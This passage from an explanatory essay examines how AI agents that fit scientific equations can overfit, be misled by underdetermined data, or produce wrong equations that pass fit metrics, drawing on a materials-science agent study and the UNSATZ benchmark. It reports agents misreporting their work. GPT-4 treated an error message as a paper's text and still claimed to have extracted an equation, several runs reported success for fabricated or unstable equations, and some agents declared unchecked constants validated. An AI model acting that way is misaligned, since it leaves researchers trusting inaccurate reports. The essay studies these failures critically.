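The usual precaution is to hold back some data as a validation set and judge candidates on it, which works well if the set is used only once. If the loop scores every candidate on the same validation set and uses the scores to guide the next proposals, the search gradually adapts to chance features of those measurements. The validation score then overstates how accurate the final equation will be on new data, even though no program fitted a constant to the validation data.

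In an experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on testing computer-using agents, a coding agent almost eliminated its validation error without improving its estimate for a new model. The agent was searching for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32 of them. It had data from six models and saw only the validation error, calculated by leaving out one model at a time. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, went from 3.90 to 4.00.

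Overfitting of this kind is often much milder. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a summary of the best strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly a short sentence. The fresh agent largely matched the original performance without using the validation set. A strategy this short can hold little information about particular validation examples. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs, that result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

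Equations are short too, which should help. But Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while the agent in *cua-speedrun* had six models, and many scientific datasets are closer in size to six than to 5,000.

An equation that passed one test by luck has no advantage on a fresh test set, which nobody has used for fitting or selection. If three wrong equations passed by chance, each again has only a 1 per cent chance of passing an equally strict new test, so the chance that any survives is about 3 per cent. The set stays fresh only if the researcher doesn't return to the search after seeing the result. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, reports that using one validation set for both search and final selection causes overfitting that worsens as the search gets longer.

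### What a good test score guarantees

Statistical learning theory makes this precise. Let R(f) be the expected error of an equation f on new data, and R̂(f) its average error on n measurements, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose there are m candidates, all fixed before anyone looks at the measurements. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

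The expected error is at most the measured error plus a margin. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, m, and shrinks as the number of measurements increases. For the bound to hold with 95 per cent probability for 300 candidates, the margin is 0.03 with 5,000 measurements. With 20 measurements it is 0.48, which is almost useless. Testing a single chosen equation on new measurements sets m = 1 and reduces the margin to 0.02 with 5,000 measurements and 0.30 with 20.

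In a proposal loop, m has to count every equation the loop could have proposed if the scores had been different, not just those it did. In one experiment, Bertran and colleagues kept m small by telling the agent only whether each attempt beat the previous best. Their agents did at least as well with that one bit of feedback as with full scores.

Because constants vary continuously, a form such as a·e^(bt) covers infinitely many equations, and counting candidates no longer works. The version that Xiao and colleagues use replaces the count with a measure of flexibility:

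R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2λ𝓡(H) + M√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

H is the set of equations the search allows. Its Rademacher complexity, 𝓡(H), measures how well these equations can match random patterns of pluses and minuses. M is the largest possible error on one measurement, and λ limits how quickly the error can change with the prediction. A very flexible set of equations has a large margin, so a good fit is weak evidence of a small expected error.

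Both bounds assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, under the same conditions, so they provide no assurance outside the range of the old data. A million counts from the island's first two years could show that the fitted exponential has a very small expected error for those years, but more of them wouldn't make the bound apply to year ten. A fresh test set from the same period wouldn't help either, because the exponential fits that period well, and not by chance.

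### Penalties for complexity

Researchers often add a penalty for complexity to the fit metric. The best-known versions are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of constants, N is the number of measurements, and L is the likelihood, which is the probability of the measurements according to the fitted equation. A lower BIC is better. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) derives the BIC from probability theory. Its penalty comes from judging a form by its average fit over all plausible values of its constants instead of by its best fit. A form with many constants may fit well for one combination of values and badly for most others.

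They also add a term for the form itself:

description length = BIC/2 − ln p

where p is the probability of the form before anyone sees the data. The result is the length of the shortest message that could convey both the equation and the measurements. In their own work, p depends on how often each mathematical operation occurs in a large collection of published formulas.

Such penalties work well against overfitting. In the pendulum example from the previous section, LLM-SR selected a curve with three constants over the square-root law, which has one, because the curve's mean squared error was 0.000011 instead of 0.000013. With five measurements, that improvement lowers −2 ln L by about 0.8. The two extra constants add a penalty of 3.2 under the BIC and 4 under the AIC, so the right law would have scored better under either criterion.

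A poor rule for choosing between fit and complexity can fail even on very easy problems. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from the constant 31 plus random noise and ran PySR on the data with its default settings. PySR selects the formula at the point where extra complexity brings the largest gain in fit. It returned a needlessly complex formula every time, even with 1,000 points and little noise. Their own program, which minimises description length, always returned a constant.

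The penalty favours the wrong equation when that equation is simpler. Exponential growth has two constants and logistic growth has three. Suppose the counts on the island have random errors with a known standard deviation of one animal. The logistic law's real advantage in −2 ln L is then only 0.14, while its extra constant adds a penalty of 2 under the AIC and 1.6 under the BIC. The exponential will usually score better on both criteria. That is a reasonable result for five noisy counts, but the selected law predicts unlimited growth.

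More data can eventually reverse the choice. If the researcher repeats the counts at the same five times, the advantage of the logistic law grows in proportion to the number of counts. It exceeds the AIC's penalty after about 70 counts and the BIC's after about 190. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo show more generally that, as the amount of data grows without limit, description length selects the true equation with a probability approaching 1, provided that the true equation is among the candidates and the data distinguish it from the others. A single count in year five would distinguish the two laws with far less work than 190 early counts, since the true population is then 600 and the fitted exponential predicts about 1,240.

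### Several mechanisms behind the same observations

Sometimes no amount of data from the same kind of observation will help. Suppose the island's animals reproduce at a rate r, which falls as the population approaches K, and die at a rate d:

growth = rN(1 − N/K) − dN = (r − d)N − (r/K)N²

*Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) uses a logistic model with a death term as an example of this problem. The population's path depends only on r − d and r/K, so population measurements determine these two combinations but not r, d or K individually. For example, the population follows the logistic law from the start of this section when r = 1, d = 0 and K = 1000, and exactly the same law when r = 2, d = 1 and K = 2000.

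The difference matters once something disturbs the population. If a disease halves the birth rate r, the first population grows more slowly but still reaches 1,000. In the second, births no longer exceed deaths even when the island is nearly empty, and the population dwindles towards zero. No number of counts of the undisturbed population, however accurate, can show which will happen, but a count of dead animals would. A language model could therefore find the correct growth equation and still explain it wrongly.

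In other cases the equations themselves differ. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a solitary wave that moves at a speed c without changing shape. The wave satisfies both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and a much simpler equation under which any shape moves unchanged at speed c. A perfect recording of this wave therefore fits both equations. A recording of a wave with a different height would distinguish them, because taller waves travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, while all waves travel at the same speed under the simpler one.

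Conserved quantities cause the same difficulty. A pendulum without friction keeps the same energy E₀ throughout its swing, so the expression E − E₀ is always zero along its path. Adding a multiple of that expression to the correct equation of motion therefore doesn't affect the fit. The altered equation is wrong only for swings with a different energy. In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove that a system with a conserved quantity is never uniquely discoverable from a single path if the search allows all analytic functions, a broad class of smooth functions. They also prove that the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, is discoverable within the same class because its path explores enough of the possible states. Many standard test problems are chaotic, which may have made equation-discovery methods look more reliable than they are on non-chaotic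 ones.

### One fluent story

Tyler McCormick, a statistician and sociologist at the University of Washington, argues in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) that good predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to establish a mechanism. His argument about AI in science centres on underdetermination. Scientists usually observe proxies, which are measurable traces of the things that drive a system, and many mechanisms can leave the same traces. In the nineteenth century, foul air did predict disease, and the sanitation that believers in "bad air" recommended often improved health. These observations also fit germ theory, because sewage produced both the smell and the infection.

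McCormick treats a mechanism as the answer to a specific question, such as what would happen if the birth rate halved. The data identify the answer if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same one. If two compatible mechanisms give different answers, any method that returns a single answer will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The proof is that both mechanisms produce the same data, so the method cannot tell them apart, however much data of the same kind it has.

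His worked example uses Gregor Mendel's peas. In the second generation of Mendel's cross, the four combinations of round or wrinkled and yellow or green peas occur in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that gives every pea, whatever its parents, a 3/4 chance of being round and an independent 3/4 chance of being yellow. In a testcross, where a plant with mixed inheritance is crossed with a wrinkled-green one, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

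McCormick simulated such data and trained 60 small neural networks on the second generation alone, then 60 more on data from several labelled crosses, including the testcross. He used both groups to predict the testcross. Among the networks with nearly the best fit, a measure of disagreement was 0.095 for those trained on the second generation alone and 0.029 for those trained on the labelled crosses. The networks trained on the second generation alone predicted, on average, that nearly half the peas would be round and yellow, when the correct share is a quarter.

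Language models add a problem McCormick calls "narrative collapse", in which a model turns a set of incompatible explanations into one polished account that appears better supported than it is. Listing several factors doesn't solve this unless the answer also makes clear which explanations exclude each other and what evidence would distinguish them. In a long conversation, a model may then defend and elaborate its first explanation. Human scientists do the same, but a language model produces such accounts much faster and in far greater numbers. McCormick doesn't measure how often narrative collapse happens, and calls that an empirical question. The pea experiment supports his claim about underdetermination, but it involved no language models, so it provides no evidence about narrative collapse.

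He proposes three standards for any work that claims to have found a mechanism:

- A "mechanism card" lists the assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what they settle and what they leave open. It must include at least one test that could rule the mechanism out.
- A "multiplicity statement" reports all the compatible mechanisms, or the range of their answers, when the data cannot decide between them.
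- "Mechanism-discriminating evaluation" tests the claim where the alternatives would differ, for example under an intervention or in a new environment.

In the island example, the card would state the assumption that no animals die and list a count of deaths as the way to test it. Without that count, the multiplicity statement would give both answers about the birth rate.

The best reply is that scientists rarely search among all possible mechanisms. McCormick is mainly concerned with flexible models trained on many indirect measurements, whereas equation discovery usually involves a few directly measured variables and short formulas. Data can often single out one equation from such a restricted set. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues reliably recovered the true equation when noise was low, and Shumaylov and colleagues show that knowing a conservation law in advance can make a system discoverable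 when the data alone would not. A preference for simple laws has also served physics well for centuries.

McCormick accepts much of this. He argues that successful equation discovery supports his position because it relies on explicit restrictions on the equations or the experiment. But he points out that a preference for simplicity is also an assumption, which researchers should state and test. The island example supports this point, since the simpler law there is the wrong one. The reply is convincing when independent knowledge justifies the restriction and the data cover the conditions of interest. It is much weaker when the restriction rests only on a language model having proposed a short and familiar formula.

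He also agrees that partial evidence is useful, and his standards apply only to claims of a mechanism, not to equations offered for prediction.

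## Four materials-science equations fitted by an autonomous agent

Alfred and Sundararaghavan gave an agent four tasks in materials science and published the equations it produced, along with the fitted constants and fit metrics. Their study shows in unusual detail how an incorrect equation can pass for a correct one. Readers can recalculate many of the published numbers, and some are wrong in ways that R² could not reveal.

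The agent ran on GPT-4 or GPT-5. Both models were several generations old by late 2026, so the study is weak evidence of how often current systems make such errors.

### How the agent works

The agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation, in which the model writes a short plan, calls one of a fixed set of tools, and reads the tool's output. The tools load the data, produce an equation, fit its constants by least squares, calculate R² and draw plots.

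The model first recalls the equation from memory, without access to outside sources, and then turns it into code. The agent runs the code on sample inputs to check that it works and gives plausible values. Some other agents use a stored template if the model fails at this stage. Alfred and Sundararaghavan left out this fallback so that completing a task would depend on the model's own knowledge.

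The agent was meant to stop if the model recalled an incorrect equation, but none of its tools can detect one. Testing on sample inputs catches broken code and absurd values, and R² measures only how well the equation fits the data. The agent also doesn't work out the equation from the data. In the first task, for example, the prompt names the Hall–Petch equation and a tool queries the model for it. The first three tasks therefore mainly test recall.

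### Two textbook laws

Metals are made of small crystals called grains, and a metal with finer grains is usually stronger. The Hall–Petch equation describes this:

σ = σ₀ + k/√d

Here σ is the stress at which the metal starts to deform permanently, d is the average grain diameter, and σ₀ and k are material constants. The data were 13 measurements that Barnett, Keshavarz, Beer and Atwell had published from compression tests on a magnesium alloy with grains 3 to 23 micrometres across. Both models recalled the equation correctly. The fit gave σ₀ = 38.46 megapascals (MPa) and k = 9.48, with an R² of 0.95. Alfred and Sundararaghavan counted the task as a success.

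However, the study gives the unit of k as MPa·μm^½, which is wrong. That unit requires grain size in micrometres, and the equation then predicts strengths of 44 MPa for 3-micrometre grains and 40 MPa for 23-micrometre grains. The measured strengths range from 97 to 202 MPa. With grain size in millimetres, the same constants give 212 and 101 MPa, close to the measurements. The data file must therefore have been in millimetres, and k should be about 300 in the stated unit.

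The agent's log shows that when the agent loaded the file, the tool reported grain sizes from "0.00" to "0.02" micrometres, which would be about a thousand times too small for this alloy. The researchers may have written the wrong unit label into the tool themselves, but GPT-5 went on to the next step without comment. R² can't be used to detect this kind of error, because changing the unit changes k but leaves every prediction the same. An engineer who used the published constants for a grain size of 5 micrometres would get 43 MPa instead of about 173.

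The second task was to fit the Paris law for fatigue cracks, da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, to data from a 3D-printed titanium alloy. Both models recalled the law, and both used a tool that selected 29 of the 40 measurements as belonging to the stable stage of crack growth, where the law holds. The fit gave an exponent m of 3.26 and an R² of 0.995.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan note that this exponent is within the expected range, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool looks for a stretch of data where the slope, which is the exponent, is between 2 and 4. The fitted exponent also matches the fitting program's starting estimate to four decimal places, although C changed by 8 per cent, so the program may have stopped before it adjusted the exponent. Growth rates of at most a hundred-thousandth of a metre per cycle produce squared errors so small that a program with standard settings can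 treat them as zero.

### Kuhn's equation, term by term

Kuhn's equation is much less widely known, and neither model recalled it completely. It applies to conjugated molecules, in which some electrons can move along a chain of alternating single and double bonds. The equation predicts the HOMO–LUMO gap, which is the energy needed to lift an electron from the highest filled level to the lowest empty one. This gap largely determines which colours of light the molecule absorbs.

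ΔE = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N)

N is the number of mobile electrons, L is the length of the path they move along, h is Planck's constant and m is the mass of an electron.

The first term treats the chain as a box in which the electrons move freely. Quantum mechanics allows an electron in such a box only certain energies, which are j²h²/8mL² for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each level holds two electrons, so N electrons fill the lowest N/2 levels. Lifting one electron to the next level takes

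(h²/8mL²)[(N/2 + 1)² − (N/2)²] = (h²/8mL²)(N + 1)

The "+ 1" therefore follows directly from counting the levels.

In an empty box, the gap would shrink to zero as the chain grew. Real chains keep a gap because their mobile electrons have slightly lower energy near the double bonds than near the single ones, as Wolfram's *Free-Electron Model for Linear Polyenes* explains. The constant V₀ is the gap that would remain in an infinitely long chain, and the factor (1 − 1/N) reduces its contribution in shorter chains. V₀ is the only constant the program has to fit.

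The data came from *Computational study of optical absorption spectra of helicenes* (Sundararaghavan, Varshney and Simone, 2023). Helicenes are molecules of benzene rings joined in a spiral, like a spring. A helicene with n rings has N = 4n + 2 mobile electrons, and L is 3n + 3 times the carbon–carbon bond length of 1.4 ångströms. The gaps were calculated with an approximation that tends to underestimate them. The agent fitted the data for helicenes with 6 to 16 rings.

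### The equation with two errors fits better

Alfred and Sundararaghavan gave the agent two versions of the task. The model had to recall the equation in one and extract it from the helicene paper in the other. The table gives the published results, where A is h²/8mL² and energies are in electronvolts (eV).

| Task | Model | Equation | V₀ (eV) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | GPT-4 | A·N + V₀ | 1.5996 | 0.9764 |
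| Recall | GPT-5 | A(N + 1) + V₀ | 1.5809 | 0.9712 |
| Extraction | GPT-4 | A(N + 1) + V₀ | 1.5996 | 0.9764 |
| Extraction | GPT-5 | A(N + 1) + V₀(1 − 1/N) | 1.6193 | 0.9770 |

In the recall task, GPT-5 and GPT-4 both left out the factor (1 − 1/N), and GPT-4 also wrote N instead of N + 1. Yet GPT-4's equation has a higher R² than GPT-5's, almost as high as the complete equation's.

The reason is that GPT-4's two errors partly cancel. For six rings, N is 26, and leaving out the factor (1 − 1/N) raises the predicted gap by 0.062 eV. Writing N instead of N + 1 lowers it by 0.044 eV, so the prediction is about 0.019 eV too high. For sixteen rings, the two errors are 0.025 and 0.007 eV, which makes the prediction 0.017 eV too high. The net error is also close to 0.02 eV at every length in between, so the fitting program corrects for it by lowering V₀ by 0.02 eV.

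GPT-5 made only the first error, which is 0.062 eV at six rings and 0.025 eV at sixteen. A single constant cannot correct the error at both lengths, so the program fitted a value in between, and the predictions are too high for short molecules and too low for long ones. The next table shows the gaps, in electronvolts, that each equation predicts with its fitted constant.

| Rings | Complete equation | GPT-5's recall | GPT-4's recall |
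|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (outside the data) | 3.149 | 3.201 | 3.134 |
| 6 | 2.732 | 2.756 | 2.731 |
| 11 | 2.280 | 2.277 | 2.281 |
| 16 | 2.089 | 2.075 | 2.086 |
| Infinitely many | 1.619 | 1.581 | 1.600 |

Within the range of the data, GPT-4's equation differs from the complete one by at most 0.003 eV, while the complete equation typically misses the calculated gaps by 0.03 eV. Sundararaghavan and colleagues found that a helicene with an odd number of rings has about the same gap as the next larger one, so the gap falls in steps. All three equations give smooth curves, which probably explains part of the 0.03 eV error.

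A complexity penalty that counts fitted constants would not help here, since each equation has exactly one. A penalty on formula length would favour GPT-4's version, which is the shortest. A proposal loop that ranked the two recalled equations by error would keep GPT-4's and discard GPT-5's, although GPT-5's is closer to the correct form.

Alfred and Sundararaghavan suggest testing predictions outside the fitted range as one way to detect such errors. For GPT-4's equation, the test would have to go far outside that range. With four rings, it differs from the complete equation by only 0.015 eV, which is still less than the typical error. With two rings, the difference reaches 0.09 eV, but that molecule is naphthalene, which is flat and not a helicene.

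A reader couldn't spot the problem from the value of V₀ either. GPT-4's 1.5996 eV is almost identical to the 1.6 eV that Sundararaghavan and colleagues used. But they also gave their value as 0.06 hartrees, which is 1.63 eV before rounding, and the complete equation's 1.6193 eV is closer to that.

### Two mistakes in the published figures

The results table lists A(N + 1) + V₀ twice, with an R² of 0.9712 in the recall task and 0.9764 in the extraction task. The same equation fitted to the same data should give the same R².

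The V₀ of 1.5996 and the R² of 0.9764 belong to GPT-4's recalled equation, A·N + V₀, not to the one it reported in the extraction task. V₀ is an added constant, so its best-fit value is the average difference between the data and the rest of the equation. Changing N + 1 to N lowers each prediction by A, so the best-fit V₀ must rise by the average of A. For one helicene of each size from 6 to 16 rings, that average is 0.0187 eV, exactly the difference between 1.5996 and 1.5809. Either GPT-4's code in the extraction task did not match the equation it reported, or somebody entered the recall figures twice.

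This weakens Alfred and Sundararaghavan's statement, based on the extraction figures, that the fit is nearly identical without the factor (1 − 1/N). Leaving out only that factor lowers R² by 0.0058, not 0.0006. Their broader warning about fit metrics still stands, because few people would reject an equation with an R² of 0.9712.

The study also overstates the effect of leaving out the factor (1 − 1/N), giving it as at most 16 per cent for the smallest molecule and 6 per cent for the largest. Those percentages use the number of rings, 6 and 16, for N. The study defines N as the number of electrons, which runs from 26 to 66, so the effect is between 3.8 and 1.5 per cent of V₀. The fitting program evidently used the electron counts, because V₀ fell by 2.4 per cent without the factor, which is the average of 1/N for those counts. With ring counts it would have fallen by about 10 per cent. The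 mistake is only in the discussion, but it makes the omission look easier to detect than it is.

### Extracting the equation from a paper

In the extraction task, the agent had to find the equation in the helicene paper. GPT-5's first attempt to read the PDF returned a single character. It recognised the failure, fetched a web version of the paper and extracted the complete equation.

GPT-4 treated an error message as the text of the paper and, according to the results, still "extracted" A(N + 1) + V₀. If it never read the paper, the equation probably came from its memory. Alfred and Sundararaghavan offer another explanation, that the missing factor may be easy to overlook in the paper. That seems unlikely, because the factor is part of the paper's only numbered equation.

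This error is harder for a user to spot than incomplete recall. Someone who knows that an equation came from a model's memory has a reason to check it. A citation to a paper that contains the correct equation removes that reason, and a user can't tell from R² whether the agent read the paper.

Kuhn's equation is only an approximation, even when copied perfectly. Naqvi (2015), in *Extrapolating from a homologous series of oligomers to the infinite-mer*, argues that the box model behind it is a poor basis for predicting the gaps of very long chains. He fitted an extended version with three constants to calculated gaps for chains of two to eight thiophene rings, and it matched them to about 0.01 eV. But for a chain of fifty rings it predicted a gap of 1.89 eV, while the calculated value was 2.06 eV. When he fitted longer and longer chains, one of the constants fell steadily from 12.6 to 4.2,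 a sign that the equation's form is wrong. Hans Kuhn himself had noticed the same drift.

The complete equation is therefore the right answer to the recall task, but it is not an exact law of helicenes because, for example, it doesn't describe their spiral shape. Sundararaghavan and colleagues point out that only the choice of V₀ can account for the shape, so even in the correct equation the constant absorbs some missing physics.

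### An equation that nobody had written

The last task had no accepted equation to recall. Sundararaghavan and colleagues had calculated how the gap of a nine-ring helicene changes when the spiral is stretched or compressed. Compression lowers the gap, while stretching raises it until the molecule is 25 per cent longer and then lowers it. They attribute the rise to the turns of the spiral moving apart, which reduces the overlap between electron clouds on neighbouring turns. They attribute the later fall to changes in the bonds along the outer edge, which let electrons spread more easily.

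Alfred and Sundararaghavan gave the agent Kuhn's equation and asked it to add the effect of strain. Each model produced different equations from run to run. GPT-4's included simple linear changes and piecewise functions, with separate formulas for different ranges of strain. They varied even though GPT-4's temperature was set to only 0.1, which keeps a model's output fairly consistent. GPT-5's equations varied even more. Some runs produced no equation, but the agent reported success in those that did.

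The study prints one of GPT-5's equations as a representative example. It multiplies V₀ by 1 + γ, where ε is the strain and

γ = 2.5ε(1 − ε/0.25)

It also changes the length of the box, to L(1 + ε) under compression and L(1 + ε²) under tension. The calculations show the largest gap at 25 per cent strain, but γ peaks at 12.5 per cent and returns to zero at 25 per cent. Since the box is also longer by then, the equation predicts a smaller gap at 25 per cent strain than in the unstretched molecule. The 0.25 in the formula seems to refer to the strain at which the gap should be largest, but it would have to be 0.5 for γ to peak there.

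The equation does worse under compression. At 40 per cent, a strain included in the original calculations, 1 + γ is −1.6 and the predicted gap is negative, which is impossible by definition. The equation may be misprinted, because a curve like this would look obviously wrong next to the data. As printed, it has a recognisable structure and a constant that looks meaningful, but it does not reproduce the one feature that the constant seems to represent.

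The 0.25 probably did not come from the data either, because GPT-5 usually wrote its equation in the first step, before it loaded any measurements. The number could have come from the instructions inside the tool, or from the helicene paper if that was in GPT-5's training data.

In their abstract, Alfred and Sundararaghavan present this task as evidence that the agent can suggest new predictive relationships. Later in the paper, they use a piecewise equation from the task as their example of pure fabrication. The second description is better supported, because nothing in the published equation follows from the overlap of neighbouring turns or the changes in the bonds, and they report no fit metric for it.

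### Four types of failure

Alfred and Sundararaghavan sort the agent's errors into four types:

- **Plausible hallucination** includes GPT-4's version of Kuhn's equation.
- **Extraction failure with confident continuation** is what happened when GPT-4 treated an error message as the content of a paper.
- **Functional instability** means that the form of the equation changes from run to run while each run reports success.
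- **Pure fabrication** includes the piecewise equation from the strain task.

The types overlap, since an invented equation may also change with every run, but they need different checks. Repeating the strain task was enough to show that the agent did not answer consistently. Repetition might not expose a plausible hallucination, because a model that has learned an incomplete equation can produce the same one every time. Comparing the equation with the original paper would expose the error, but only if such a paper exists.

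Alfred and Sundararaghavan say that all four types produce results that pass conventional validation. Their evidence is strongest for Kuhn's equation, where they report metrics for both the complete and incomplete forms. The Hall–Petch task adds an example that they did not notice and that fits none of the four types. The model recalled the right equation and the program fitted it well, but the published constant has the wrong unit.

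The study cannot show how common these failures are. It covers four relationships and two models, with one dataset for each relationship. Under the heading "fitting success rate" for the first three tasks, it reports only that both agents finished. For the strain task, it mentions multiple runs but not how many there were, how many different equations they produced, or how many produced none.

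## How often current agents find the right model

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested agents running on nine recent language models on 80 computer-generated systems whose true equations the researchers knew but the agents did not. The agent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found an adequate model for 48 of the systems, and the one with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for 38. The other seven agents did so for between 17 and 24 each.

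UNSATZ takes its name from *ansatz*, physicists' word for the trial form of a solution. Most earlier tests provide part of that form. In LLM-SRBench, for example, the agent receives a finished dataset and the meaning of every variable. In UNSATZ, agents choose their own experiments and must work out which quantities the system contains, including latent states, which affect the system but are not measured.

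### How UNSATZ works

Each system, or "world", is a short program of equations that a generator creates from a private random seed, so the agents cannot have seen it in training. There are four worlds from each of 20 domains, including mechanics, ecology, spectroscopy and networks. In 12 of the domains, the generator also discards any world whose equations match one of 300 named laws.

At the start, the agent reads a short description of the setting, the measured signals and how much of its budget each experiment uses. In one ecology world, it can record two populations and adjust the supply of a nutrient, with a budget of 243 units. The description omits the fact that each population grows on a hidden resource, which the other population depletes. It does include a warning that some signals may be uninformative, for example because they contain only noise or repeat another signal after a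 delay.

A standard run in an ecology world uses one or two units of the agent's budget. A run in which the agent holds one population at a fixed value to see how the other responds uses six to nine. An exact reading of a latent state at one moment uses 15 to 40. Ji and colleagues set each budget at 2.5 to 4 times the units needed for a set of experiments that is sufficient to fit the true equations. An agent therefore has enough budget to recover from a wrong first guess, but not enough to run every experiment.

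The agent writes its candidate model in the same language as the hidden program, so it could always write the true equations. The agent cannot run its own code. Instead, a single fitting program estimates the constants of every candidate and reports the training error, a scaled mean squared error on the data the agent has obtained. A failure should therefore reflect the agent's equations or experiments, not its fitting method.

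Only the last submission counts, and the score includes no in-range test. The hidden tests come in up to three groups: runs from starting values or inputs outside the ordinary range, runs with interventions, and runs several times longer than a standard one. For each group, the scoring program divides the typical error of the predictions by the spread of the true signal, so that 0.1 means an error a tenth as large as the system's own variation. The error for the whole world is that of the worst group:

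E = max(E_range, E_intervention, E_long)

An agent solves a world if E is below 0.1. If the system behaves randomly, the program compares predicted and true probability distributions instead. The exponential law from the island example would fail, because the long tests last ten times as long as a standard run in most worlds that change over time.

### The results

Each agent had one attempt at each world. The table divides the worlds into four kinds: systems that change over time, systems that also vary in space, static or causal relations, and random processes.

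| Language model | Solved (of 80) | Over time (36) | In space (12) | Static, causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
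| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude is statistically significant, and so is Claude's over the rest, but the order of the other seven models could be due to chance. Limits on text length also caused some of those seven models' failures. Qwen 3.8 Max reached its limit in 40 of its 80 attempts. Single attempts are also fairly noisy. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude repeated one world from each domain, the outcome was the same as on the first attempt 78 per cent of the time.

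On the 64 worlds without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 and Claude solved 31. Nine conventional methods, including PySR and several neural networks, together solved only 14, although they could use up to three datasets for each world. They were competitive only on static and causal relations, where they solved 10 of 16.

GPT-6 Astra's 60 per cent does not estimate how often it would find the right model in real research. The agent solved every world that varied in space but only half of those that changed over time, so a different mixture would have produced a different total. Real research is easier in some respects, since an agent can usually run code, read the literature and rely on known principles that randomly generated equations need not obey. It is harder in others, because measurements from a poorly understood cell or river may not meet the conditions that the test guarantees.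 The ecology worlds have a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40, and every world has a true model that the agent can write down and enough budget to fit it.

The 40 per cent that it failed is not a rate of spurious equations either, because a failed model may also fit the purchased data badly and so mislead nobody. But some agents were confident without good reason. In one spectroscopy world, the agents with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek wrote programs that ignored the four experimental settings, and both submitted constants that they declared validated. Claude made the same mistake at first, but it tested its program on a minimal example and reached an error of 0.016.

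### Enough data, wrong equations

The nine agents failed in 490 of 720 attempts. To check whether they had collected poor data, Ji and colleagues fitted the constants in the true equations to the data from each failed attempt. The fitted equation passed the hidden tests in 268 cases (55 per cent). In another 180, it passed only if the fitting started from the true constants. The data were inadequate in just the remaining 42 cases, where the equation failed even from that starting point.

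In the 180 cases, an agent with the right equations might have failed for lack of good starting values, because local minima can make a proposal loop discard a correct form. But the fitting program was not the main obstacle. Ji and colleagues refitted 248 failed models with four times as many starting points and a longer search from each, and none passed.

In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved, they also fitted its equations to data from agents that had failed, and the equations passed in 193 of 210 cases. When they fitted the failing agents' equations to GPT-6 Astra's data, only 11 of 197 passed, so better data would have helped few of the wrong models pass.

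Data that are sufficient to estimate the constants in the true equations may still not show which equations are true. This is the underdetermination that McCormick describes. The agent's wrong model may have fit some of the 268 datasets as well as the true model did. In those cases, the agent's mistake was to stop before running an experiment that would distinguish the two.

Latent states explain part of the difficulty. Among non-random worlds that change over time or in space, excluding the networks, where agents can measure every node, agents solved 71 per cent of those with no latent state and 23 per cent of those with at least one. But when Ji and colleagues gave four agents recordings of every latent state in 18 worlds, successes rose only from 8 to 17 out of 72. In the other 55 attempts, the agents had all the variables but still wrote the wrong equations.

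In a network of twelve connected nodes, for example, the agents with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek both found all sixteen connections, but they described the influence of one node on another differently. GPT-6 Astra used tanh(xⱼ − xᵢ), which levels off as the difference grows, and had an error of 0.094. DeepSeek used a straight line and had an error of 0.97. In ordinary runs, the nodes start within 0.2 of zero, so two of them differ by at most 0.4. A straight line is almost right in that range, since tanh(0.4) is 0.38. The out-of-range tests start the nodes up to 1.2 from zero, so two of them can differ by 2.4. The tanh of 2.4 is only 0.98, so a line with a slope of 1 gives an influence more than twice as large as it should be.

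Agents also tend to model uninformative signals, even though the description warns about them. Of 127 final models for worlds with such signals, 115 included an equation for at least one of them. An equation for a delayed copy or for pure noise uses up constants and latent states that the model needs to describe the real system.

### A better fit and a worse model

DeepSeek's final model for another ecology world had a training error 76 per cent lower than its first model's on the same eight runs, but the error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126.

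The first model contained the term −0.054b³, where b is the size of the second population. This term slows growth when the population is large. In the final model, DeepSeek replaced it with a term in b² whose strength depended on the nutrient supply. At the lowest supply, the equation became

db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The population shrinks when b is below 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97, and grows when b is above that value, faster as the population gets larger. In the purchased runs at the lowest supply, b never went above 0.97, so nothing in them contradicted the equation. The table compares the discarded term with the growth rate in the final model at the lowest supply.

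| Population b | Discarded term, −0.054b³ | Growth rate in the final model |
|---|---|---|
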